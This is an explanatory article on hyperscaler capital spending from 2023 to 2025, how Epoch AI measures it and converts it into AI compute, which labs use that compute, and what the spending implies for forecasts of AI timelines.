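# Big Tech's AI Capital Spending, 2023 to 2025, and What It Implied for AI Timelines

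## What the companies spent and how Epoch AI measures it

Four American technology companies, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon and Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram), raised their combined yearly spending on long-lived assets from $155 billion in 2023 to $416 billion in 2025. Most of the money went into data centers and the chips inside them, and the companies cited artificial intelligence as a main reason. The industry uses the term "hyperscalers" for companies that run data centers on the largest scale. Oracle, a smaller database and cloud company, often counts as a fifth.

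AI forecasters are interested in this spending because developers train and run their models on these chips. If more computing power makes models more capable, how quickly companies buy it is a clue to how soon very capable AI might arrive.

Many of the figures in that debate come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Besides long reports, it publishes Data Insights, which are short, self-contained pieces of data work by its staff, and Gradient Updates, which are short opinion pieces. Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* page says that Epoch as a whole does not necessarily endorse the opinions in them. Isabel Juniewicz published the spending trend as a Data Insight on February 26, 2026.

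### Capex, finance leases and free cash flow

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on things it will use for years, such as land, buildings, servers and chips. The company deducts the cost from its profit gradually, as depreciation, over the years it expects to use the asset, rather than all at once when it pays.

A finance lease is a long lease that accountants treat as a purchase paid for over time. The company gets the building or the servers but pays little cash at signing. Some companies choose to count these leases as capex, and others don't.

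Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in before any investment spending. Free cash flow is what remains after subtracting cash capex. Companies adjust this slightly. For example, Meta also subtracts repayments on its finance leases, and Amazon adds back proceeds from selling property.

Microsoft's results for the last quarter of 2025 show how much the definition of capex matters. On its earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported capex of $37.5 billion. Of this, $29.9 billion was cash paid for property and equipment and $6.7 billion was finance leases, mostly for large data center sites. The remaining $0.9 billion is probably equipment that had arrived but that Microsoft had not yet paid for, which its definition also includes. Operating cash flow was $35.8 billion, so free cash flow, which subtracts only the cash paid for property and equipment, was $5.9 billion. Subtracting the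 full $37.5 billion instead would give a shortfall of $1.7 billion.

### Spending by company

The yearly figures below are in billions of dollars and come from a long-running Platformonomics series by the blogger Charles Fitzgerald. *Follow the CAPEX* supplies the figures for 2022, the 2024 edition those for 2023, the 2025 edition those for 2024, and *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* those for 2025.

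| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 67.5 | 53.7 | 83.9 | 134.7 |
| Microsoft | 28.4 | 41.2 | 75.6 | 118.0 |
| Alphabet | 31.5 | 32.3 | 52.5 | 91.5 |
| Meta | 32.0 | 28.1 | 39.2 | 72.2 |
| Total | 159.4 | 155.3 | 251.2 | 416.4 |

The total fell slightly in 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Only Microsoft, whose data centers ran ChatGPT, raised its spending sharply that year, by 45%. Amazon still had excess warehouse space from overbuilding during the pandemic, and it also cut investment in its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), by 10% to $24.8 billion. Investment in AWS then rose to $53.3 billion in 2024 and $96.5 billion in 2025. Alphabet's spending barely changed in 2023 and grew 63% in 2024. By 2025 capex had reached 44% of revenue at Meta and 39% at Microsoft, records for both.

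Company accounts agree with the table. Amazon (2026) reported $131.8 billion of purchases and $2.9 billion of new finance leases for 2025, which add up to the table's $134.7 billion. Meta (2026) reported $69.7 billion of purchases and $2.5 billion of finance lease repayments, or $72.2 billion. The table therefore combines figures that are not quite comparable, because Amazon's lease figure is the value of assets newly leased during the year, while Meta's is money paid that year on leases signed earlier.

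### Why published totals differ

Much of the disagreement between published totals comes from how many companies they count. Voronoi, a publisher of data graphics, includes Oracle and puts 2025 capital spending at $448 billion, $32 billion above the four-company total. Oracle presumably accounts for most of that gap.

Including finance leases changes Microsoft's total the most. They made up about a quarter of its 2025 spending, or $29 billion, so a chart of cash payments alone puts Microsoft well below what it actually spent. Alphabet's total is nearly the same with or without leases.

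Totals also differ because some companies' financial years don match the calendar year. Microsoft's ends in June and Oracle's in May. FactSet (2026) adds up five companies' spending by financial year and estimates more than $690 billion for fiscal 2026, which began well before January 2026 for Microsoft and Oracle. Other differences have no obvious cause. The fund manager Vanguard gives the same total as Platformonomics for 2025, but its total for 2024 is $10 billion lower.

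These totals are company-wide. That matters little for three of the four companies, but Amazon also builds warehouses and launches satellites, and about $38 billion of its 2025 capex was outside AWS.

### How Epoch AI builds its series

Epoch AI calculates capex from the companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, instead of using the companies' own capex figures. Companies must attach a standard machine-readable tag to each number in these filings, so cash paid for property has much the same label in every company's filings. Epoch AI takes two components from the tagged numbers for Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, and adds them.

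The first component is cash paid for property, plant and equipment. Four of the companies report it under the same tag and Amazon uses a near equivalent, so this part of the series is complete and fairly consistent.

The second is the value of assets newly obtained through finance leases, for which the data are less complete. Amazon and Microsoft tag the figure directly. Alphabet has done so only since 2024, but it described its earlier finance lease costs as immaterial. Meta does not use the tag, so Epoch AI infers its new leases from changes in the total value of its leased assets. Epoch AI reconstructs Oracle's new leases from the remaining value of leased assets and the amount written off during the period.

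Epoch AI then assigns the spending to calendar quarters. When a filing gives only a running total for the year, Epoch AI subtracts the previous total to isolate the quarter. Annual reports cover all twelve months, so it calculates the fourth quarter by subtracting the first three from the annual figure. Microsoft's financial quarters match calendar quarters, but Oracle's do not, so Epoch AI assigns each Oracle quarter to the calendar quarter it overlaps most. For example, September to November 2025 counts as the fourth quarter of 2025.

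Finally, Epoch AI fits an exponential curve to the eleven quarterly totals from the second quarter of 2023, just after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, to the fourth quarter of 2025. If spending is *C* and time in years is *t*, the model is

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × *g*ᵗ

where *g* is the factor by which spending grows each year. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, and ordinary least squares finds the line that lies closest to the points. The result is *g* = 1.72, or growth of 72% a year, with a 90% interval of 66% to 78%. At that rate spending doubles about every 15 months. Over the ten quarters from the first point to the last it multiplies by 3.9, hence the title of Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, nearing half a trillion dollars*.

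The interval assumes that growth was exponential, and it is narrow because the eleven points lie close to the fitted line. It gives no information about whether the companies' spending will keep growing.

The 72% growth rate also depends heavily on the starting date. Spending was flat from 2022 to 2023, so the fit begins at a low point. In the four-company table, growth averages 64% a year from 2023 to 2025 but 38% a year from 2022 to 2025. Starting at GPT-4's release is reasonable for a study of the AI boom, but 72% would be a poor estimate of how fast these companies' investment normally grows.

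Epoch AI says its estimates may be too low for companies without the exact lease tag. It also leaves out operating leases, which are closer to ordinary rental, because including them is less standard and the data are less detailed. The amounts left out can be large. In 2025, Amazon acquired $19.9 billion of assets under operating leases, up from $15.4 billion in 2024, and only $2.9 billion under finance leases. It is unclear from Amazon's results how much of the operating lease total was for data centers and how much was for warehouses.

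The measure also misses other spending. Microsoft rents AI chips from smaller firms such as CoreWeave and records the rent as an operating expense. Meta owns only 20% of the venture behind its $27 billion data center project in Louisiana and keeps the venture off its balance sheet. Because Epoch AI counts purchases when the company pays, the series lags behind deliveries. For example, the value of property that Amazon had received but not yet paid for grew by $10.2 billion in 2025. The series therefore probably understates how much capacity the companies were adding.

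### The projection for 2026

Epoch AI projected that the five companies would spend $770 billion in 2026 if the trend continued. Spending that grows by a factor of 1.72 a year grows by a factor of about 1.145 a quarter, the fourth root of 1.72. The fitted curve gave $155.1 billion for the first quarter, and multiplying by 1.145 each quarter gives roughly $178 billion, $203 billion and $233 billion for the other three. The sum is $769 billion. If the first quarter is held fixed and the growth rate varies across its 90% interval, the total ranges only from about $758 billion to $780 billion.

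In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put actual first-quarter spending at $156.1 billion, less than 1% above the projection. This first test was easy, though, because spending had been $140.6 billion in the previous quarter and any guess of a 5% to 15% rise would have been within about $9 billion of the actual figure. Spending was also slightly above the fitted curve at the end of 2025, and first-quarter growth of 11%, below the trend rate of 14.5%, brought it back to the curve.

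Later quarters make a better test, and the companies' own plans moved toward the projection as the year went on. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected their guidance for the year, here in billions of dollars:

| Company | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
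| Microsoft | 140+ | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640+ | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Microsoft gave no calendar-year figure in January, so the first number in its row is Fitzgerald's estimate.

The October total leaves out Oracle and mixes definitions. Amazon's $220 billion covers only cash, for instance, while Meta's figure includes lease repayments. If Oracle spent only the $32 billion or so a year that the gap between the 2025 totals suggests, the five companies' total would be roughly $752 billion to $772 billion.

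Actual spending points to the same range. The four companies spent more than $515 billion in the first nine months. Adding Oracle at its 2025 pace would bring the total to nearly $540 billion, compared with $536 billion on Epoch AI's curve. In the third quarter, the four spent over $210 billion, more than the curve projects for all five. With one quarter still to report, the projection is likely to be close.

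Epoch AI's curve predicted spending well for a method that includes no economics. Epoch AI had noted in February that the companies and outside analysts expected slower growth than the curve projected, and the curve was more accurate. It doesn't include how the companies will pay for their capex, which matters more as capex catches up with operating cash flow.

### How much of it was for AI

No company reports what share of its capex goes to AI. Epoch AI tried to get a better idea of that share in a second Data Insight, from March 2026, by looking at the physical assets Microsoft added in the second half of 2025. It chose Microsoft because only Microsoft and Meta publish these figures every quarter, and Microsoft, which sells cloud computing, is more typical of the group.

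The study uses gross property and equipment, which is the original price of all the property and equipment the company owns and has not yet retired. This total rises when the company buys assets and falls when it retires them. In six months it grew by $68 billion, nearly as much as in the whole previous year. Servers, network equipment and internal software made up 57% of the growth, and buildings made up 39%. The rest was land, furniture and improvements to leased property.

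The figure was about $3 billion above Epoch AI's capex measure for the same months, because equipment received but not yet paid for raised it by about $16 billion, while retired equipment lowered it by roughly $13 billion. Leaving out replacements is useful here, since swapping an old server for a new one gives little information about AI. But servers wear out much sooner than buildings and make up most retirements, so the 57% understates servers' share of what Microsoft bought.

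The breakdown is good evidence that the money went into data centers, but it cannot distinguish AI chips from ordinary servers, or the buildings meant for each. Epoch AI's title attributes the additions to "AI-related purchases", and Epoch AI relies on remarks in earnings calls and on other analysts for that attribution.

Those remarks are less precise than they sound. Microsoft said that about two thirds of its capex in the last quarter of 2025 went to short-lived assets, mainly graphics processors (GPUs), which do most AI work, and ordinary processors (CPUs). It also said that some of the new supply replaced old equipment. In July 2026 Microsoft gave the same share but named CPUs first, and said that customers were building on both AI and non-AI infrastructure. Amazon said early in 2025 that the "vast majority" of its capex was on AI for AWS. Fitzgerald called this an exaggeration, and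 Amazon's accounts support him. AWS as a whole, including its ordinary cloud business, accounted for 64% of Amazon's capex in 2024 and 72% in 2025.

Outside estimates of AI's share of capex vary with the year and the method. For 2023, Fitzgerald compared Microsoft's capex with its usual share of revenue and attributed the excess, about $9 billion or 22% of the total, to AI. For 2026, IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025), a post on an engineering society's blog, puts the share at roughly 75% for five companies but does not explain how it was derived. Treating all 2025 spending above the 2023 level as AI spending gives a crude estimate of $261 billion, or 63% of the four-company total. That could be too high, because ordinary cloud business also grew, or too low, because some of the older budget shifted to AI. A share between 60% and 75% seems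 plausible for 2025, but nobody outside the companies can confirm it.

### What analysts expected

Wall Street analysts' forecasts were too low three years in a row. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) reports that the consensus at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied growth of about 20% for the year. Actual growth exceeded 50% both times. In the four-company table, it was 62% in 2024 and 66% in 2025.

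The forecasts for 2026 also started low. Goldman Sachs put the consensus at $527 billion in December 2025, up from $465 billion before that autumn's earnings reports. By a different count, which The Next Web (2026) took from Reuters, the consensus rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. Part of that increase came from single announcements. Bloomberg's *Alphabet Plans Record Spending in Race to Win AI Customers* (2026) reported that Alphabet said in February it would spend up to $185 billion, when analysts had expected $119.5 billion.

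Analysts rely heavily on company guidance, and the companies had also underestimated their own spending. Early in 2025, Amazon forecast about $105 billion for the year, Alphabet $75 billion, and Meta between $60 billion and $65 billion. Together the three spent about 23% more than they had forecast.

Goldman Sachs saw the pattern. In a December note, it suggested, based on the size of past technology booms, that 2026 spending could exceed the consensus by as much as $200 billion, for a total of $727 billion. Under the consensus forecast it was criticizing, growth would slow from 75% in the third quarter of 2025 to 25% by the end of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, spending by the four largest spenders was still growing at 84%.

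## How the spending turned into computing power

A single multiplication converts growth in capex into growth in computing power, or compute. Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, gives the ingredients in a note to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an essay from May. Hyperscaler capex grows by about 1.7 times a year, and a dollar has historically bought about 1.3 times as much AI computing each year as the year before:

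1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2

By this calculation, compute should slightly more than double every year. Josh You gives a range of two to three times a year and estimates that the world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025.

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic of Nvidia's H100, the main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, so a chip 2.5 times as fast counts as 2.5. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates add up to about 6.9 million by the end of 2024, so the total grew 2.9-fold in 2025.

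### Why compute grew faster than the calculation implies

Most of the gap between 2.2 and 2.9 arises because they measure growth in different things. A year's capex pays for that year's new chips, so 2.2 is the growth rate of yearly additions, while 2.9 is the growth rate of the stock, meaning all the chips sold so far. After a jump in additions, the stock is still small relative to them, so it grows faster than they do.

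Chipmakers sold about 5.3 million H100-equivalents in 2024, over three quarters of the stock at the end of that year. If annual additions had grown exactly 2.2 times in 2025, they would have reached about 11.7 million, and the stock would have grown 2.7 times. If additions kept growing at that rate, the stock's growth would gradually slow to 2.2 times a year.

The rest of the gap is real. Josh You estimates that additions grew by 2.7 times in 2025, mainly because chips improved unusually fast. For each quarter since 2023, Epoch AI calculated the combined performance of the AI chips sold per dollar spent on them. The table shows the yearly results alongside the capex of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. The last row is the product of the two rows above it.

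| Growth over the previous year | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capex of the four companies | 1.62× | 1.66× |
| World spending on AI chips | 3.1× | 1.6× |
| Performance per dollar | 1.23× | 1.91× |
| Performance of all chips sold | 3.8× | 3.1× |

In 2024 chip spending tripled while capex grew by only 62%, partly because the companies spent a larger share of their capex on chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's share of capex at Microsoft and Meta rose rapidly through 2023 and reached 30% in 2024. In 2025 chip spending grew about as fast as capex, and the extra compute came from Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. The first version of Blackwell gave nearly 1.8 times as much performance per dollar as the H100. Blackwell's share of chip spending rose from zero in the third quarter of 2024 to 79% at the end of 2025.

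The 3.1 for 2025 probably overstates growth in H100-equivalents. The price study uses a different unit, in which the newest Blackwell chips score about a third more per dollar than the first ones, though a chip of either kind counts for the same number of H100-equivalents. The study also prices Google's and Amazon's own chips at what the companies pay to have them made, without the profit margin that Nvidia charges.

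The factor of 1.3 is therefore a reasonable long-run average but a poor guide to any single year. Performance per dollar barely improved from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year. Over the three years from 2023 to 2025 it grew by 49% a year, or 45% without adjusting for inflation.

### The jump in 2023

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that AI computing capacity had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022 (90% interval: 2.7 to 4.1). It described this as growth in total capacity but fitted the curve to quarterly sales, so the figure is the growth rate of the capacity added each quarter. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that these quarterly additions had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023.

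The two findings are compatible. Nvidia had started selling the H100 shortly before ChatGPT came out, and sales of the H100 line rose from about 32,000 chips in the last quarter of 2022 to 422,000 a year later. Any curve that starts in 2022 includes that jump. If additions grow sixfold in one year and 2.5-fold in each of the next two, they grow 37.5-fold in all, an average of 3.3-fold a year, even though no single year grew at that rate.

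Projections depend heavily on the growth rate used. Over three more years, additions would grow 36-fold at 3.3 times a year, compared with 16-fold at 2.5 times a year. An older Epoch AI estimate, which covered only Nvidia's chips and started in 2019, was 2.3 times a year.

The 3.3 figure also relies on Epoch AI sales data that include chips from AMD, Huawei and Amazon only from 2024, which makes growth between 2023 and 2024 look faster than it was. Epoch AI considered the effect minimal because these makers accounted for less than 10% of production in early 2024, but in its own table they account for about 25% of the compute sold in the first quarter of that year.

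The newer rate avoids both problems and is the better starting point for a forecast. It also fits the spending data. Capex grew by a factor of 1.72 a year and performance per dollar by a factor of 1.45, for a combined factor of 2.5. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant. It may also be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not booked any sales of its next chip, Rubin, by the end of July.

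### Who owns the compute

The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google was the largest owner, with about a quarter of the total, mostly in TPUs, the AI chips it designs. Meta had roughly 10%. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, according to another Epoch AI estimate.

These shares are less certain than the sales totals. Nvidia discloses that its largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue, but not how much each one buys. Epoch AI divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates and checks the result against each company's capital spending.

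### Who uses it

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. In his May essay, Josh You estimated that five frontier labs (developers of the most capable models) together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The five were OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs.

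The estimate for OpenAI is the firmest because the company published the power capacity of the data centers it uses, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert power into compute. Because OpenAI used almost only Nvidia chips, the method assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its server, networking and other equipment, so a megawatt supports roughly 690 of them. The first Blackwell version needs about 2,090 watts but is 2.5 times as fast, so a megawatt supports about 1,210 H100-equivalents.

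OpenAI's estimated compute was about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Over those two years its compute grew about 17-fold while its power capacity grew 9.5-fold, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

Epoch AI thinks there is a 10% chance that OpenAI's figures include power for cooling and other building needs, in which case OpenAI had less compute than this. As a check, Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute from the $16.3 billion it reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, and got 1.64 million.

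For the other labs Epoch AI had to rely on more guesswork. Google says that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, which includes some use of DeepMind's models, and Meta doesn't say how much it uses to recommend posts and ads. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, gives these estimates for December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents:

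| Lab | Median | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The medians add up to 6.1 million. What share of the world's working compute that represents depends on how many of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. If chips take one quarter to install after they are sold, the working total at the end of 2025 was about 16 million, the amount sold by the end of September. If they take two quarters, it was about 12 million.

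The estimate of OpenAI's compute is based on the capacity of working data centers, so a longer delay hardly changes it, but OpenAI's share of the total rises from about 11% to 14%. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta are based on chips their parent companies bought, so they fall with a longer delay. Even so, the five labs' combined share rises from about 38% with a delay of one quarter to a little under half with two. The conclusion that the labs used less than half of the total holds in both cases, but only narrowly in the second.

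There is little evidence on the actual delay. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it said "within weeks". But Nvidia may record a sale when a chip reaches a server manufacturer, well before a cloud company receives it. Overheating racks also delayed many early Blackwell installations for months.

The rest of the compute probably goes to smaller developers, to running freely available models, to recommendation systems at companies like Meta and Google, and to AI for images, biology and robotics. This share is harder to measure than the labs' share, and Josh You did not attempt a full breakdown.

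### How fast OpenAI and Anthropic are growing

By the estimate based on power, OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, faster than the threefold growth of the world's stock in 2025. That difference is uncertain, because the estimate based on cloud spending puts OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024 higher, at 506,000 H100-equivalents, which implies growth of only about 3.2 times in 2025.

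Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute grew from about 209,000 H100-equivalents to 1.19 million in 2025, but it based the first figure on spending and the second on a leaked OpenAI memo about Anthropic's power capacity. Anthropic's reported cloud spending grew only 2.7-fold that year, from $2.5 billion to $6.8 billion.

Newer spending figures give stronger evidence that both labs are growing fast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, Data Insight, November 2026) puts OpenAI's growth rate at 3x per year. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, triple what it spent in 2025.

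Spending is an imperfect measure of compute. With better chips, compute can grow faster than spending, but labs that need capacity quickly pay more for it. About $5 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter total was for short-term compute. TMTPost (2026), a Chinese technology news site, reports from the company's filing that this compute was much more expensive than the same capacity under multi-year contracts.

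### What happens when the labs run out of room

As long as the labs use a small part of the world's compute, they can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share. Josh You works through an example in which the top two labs start with 20% of the total, slightly above his estimate of 15% to 20% for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025. Their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, so their share grows by a factor of 4/3 a year. After *t* years it is

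20% × (4/3)ᵗ

which gives about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. They would reach 100% after about five and a half years. If the world's stock grew by 2.5 times a year instead, in line with the October trend, the two labs would have 65% after two and a half years and all of it in less than three and a half.

They would probably have to slow down before that. Cloud companies have committed much of the remaining compute to other customers under long contracts, and taking it over is expensive. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first large data center and part of its second for up to $15 billion a year, more than double Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025.

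Once the labs use nearly all the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. For the labs' compute to keep quadrupling every year, the world's would have to quadruple too. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute each year, capex would have to grow about 3.1-fold a year (4 ÷ 1.3). Even if compute per dollar improved as fast as it did in 2025, capex would have to more than double each year.

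Josh You starts from AI capex of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which is almost 1% of the world's yearly output. If that spending then grew by a factor of 3.1 each year, it would be more than $9 trillion in 2029. He thinks such growth is possible only if AI itself starts to speed up the economy dramatically. Otherwise, the labs' compute growth has to slow to the industry's pace within a few years.

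He does not expect AI progress to stop at that point. Companies can keep doing research and training new models with a fixed amount of compute, and chips will continue to improve. The world's stock of AI chips also keeps growing when capex is flat, because each year's chips add to those already running. If sales had stayed at their 2025 level of about 13 million H100-equivalents a year, the stock would still have grown by about 65% in 2026 and 40% in 2027.

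## What the spending implied for AI timelines

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some high level of capability. The argument linking them to capital spending is that the spending buys compute, which developers use to train larger models and run more experiments, and this makes their models more capable. Compute cannot grow this fast for many more years, because the cost would run into trillions of dollars. So if some amount of compute is enough for very capable AI, developers are more likely to reach that amount in any one year of the boom than in any one year after it.

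Suppose the compute required for very capable AI is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next several tenfold increases. If compute grows 3.5 times a year, it covers 0.54 of a tenfold step each year. If growth slows to 1.55 times a year, it covers only 0.19, and the yearly chance of reaching the threshold falls by almost two thirds. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that some people inside the labs described their timelines as "bimodal" for this reason, with very capable AI arriving either during the build-out or much later. The post calls this a bit overstated.

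Some parts of the argument rest on better evidence than others. Epoch AI has measured how much compute the capex bought and estimated how much of it the labs use. Nobody knows how much compute very capable AI needs, or whether compute alone would be enough. The evidence linking compute to capability is of middling strength. Compute and capability have both grown exponentially, but so have research staff and algorithmic efficiency, so it's impossible to tell from the trends alone whether compute, staff or algorithms caused the progress.

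In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tried to isolate the effect of compute by comparing models that share the same algorithms but differ in size. They measured capability by time horizon, a metric from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, ten times the training compute was associated with a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The relationship held over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, though it leveled off somewhat at the top. The researchers do not consider evidence from two model families decisive.

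### Forecasts built on the spending

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of this kind in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026 and a single training cluster costing more than $1 trillion by 2030. The 2026 figure looks about right. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend around $730 billion this year. If 60% to 75% of that is for AI, the share that seemed plausible for 2025, these four companies alone will spend $440 billion to $550 billion on AI. The trillion-dollar cluster is much harder to reach because a large share of the industry's spending would have to go into one system.

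The writer Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, by 2030. He thought growth in inputs would either produce AGI by about then or slow down. His core claim was that larger training runs, reinforcement learning, longer thinking time and better software for running agents would all keep improving models through 2028. He revisits this claim in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, made a similar case in January 2026 and called 2028 to 2032 a possible make-or-break period. By 2032, at current growth rates, AI would use a huge fraction of the world's chips, electricity and technical staff, and the next model might cost $1 trillion or even $10 trillion to train.

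*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, depicts AI taking over AI research during 2027. According to *Finance and AI Timelines*, a critical post from the same spring, the scenario assumes that about a year later, data center investment would be half a trillion dollars a year, while the leading company's revenue would be only $26 billion. The post objected that investors would lose patience and push the labs toward profitable products, which would slow research.

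Investment arrived roughly on the schedule in *AI 2027*. The five hyperscalers' total capex ran at an annual rate of $624 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the largest four reached an annual rate of over $840 billion in the third, so the AI share probably passed $500 billion around the middle of the year. Revenue was well above the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026. By Todd's figures, Anthropic was at about $65 billion that month.

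Capability has lagged behind the AI 2027 scenario more than spending has. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, raised that estimate to about 75% in July 2026. Compute grew mostly on pace, except possibly in the size of single training runs. Their best guess in February 2026 was that no lab had done a substantially larger training run than the one behind GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. If so, the extra compute had gone into experiments, reinforcement learning and serving users rather than larger single runs.

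Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect compute growth to slow. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Slower growth in training compute and staff would move it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### Longer lead times

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) that growth would slow even if investors had the money. Returns are too uncertain for anyone to pay for a thousandfold increase at once. Investors are more likely to fund perhaps a tenfold increase, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next one. Each round takes at least as long as the lead time, here the time from planning a project to deploying the model. Lead time grows with the size of the project, because larger projects run into slower constraints:

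| Main constraint | Lab's investment in compute | Lead time (years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

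From the top row to the bottom, investment increases tenfold four times and lead time grows by four to five years, which gives Edelman and Ho's rule of about one extra year per tenfold increase. In 2025 OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing by a factor of 2.2 each year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Edelman and Ho estimate that longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

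The five-year delay is longer than the rule seems to imply. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold steps, so adding a year for each step would delay the cluster by less than two years. Edelman and Ho let the delays accumulate, presumably because investors have to wait through the longer lead time in every round. The 2035 date therefore depends on the number of rounds, which is hard to know in advance.

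They are more confident in the direction of the effect than in its size. They find it plausible that lead times grow by four months per tenfold increase "instead of 8 months", though their main estimate is a year. xAI built its first large data center in 122 days, compared with the typical one to two years, and a government crash program could also shorten lead times. Investors might also learn to predict returns without waiting for a finished model. The argument applies to a lab's total compute, and a lab can keep scaling its largest training runs about fivefold a year for another year or two by giving them a larger share of that total.

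So far the labs have sped up their spending on compute. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, well above the 2.2-fold growth that Edelman and Ho extrapolated. Renting helps explain this, because a lab can use capacity that a cloud company has already built instead of waiting for construction. Lead times should matter more as the labs use up the capacity that other companies now hold.

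### Slower growth after 2028

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, worked out what would happen once budgets stopped rising. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Its site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, with about 160 times the computing speed, which is growth of 3.55 times a year. Better chips contribute about 1.4 times a year and larger budgets the rest. If this trend continued, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks probably can't happen unless AI has become far more capable by then.

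With flat budgets, only the factor of 1.4 from better chips remains. Compute for training would grow about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028 and then need another 22 years to do so again. In the discussion under the post, Nesov accepted a milder slowdown, in which budgets still grow by 10% a year:

1.1 × 1.4 ≈ 1.55

This brings the second 2,000-fold increase forward from about 2050 to about 2045. Another commenter expected AI progress itself to slow visibly only around 2031 or 2032, because labs need time to learn to use the compute they already have.

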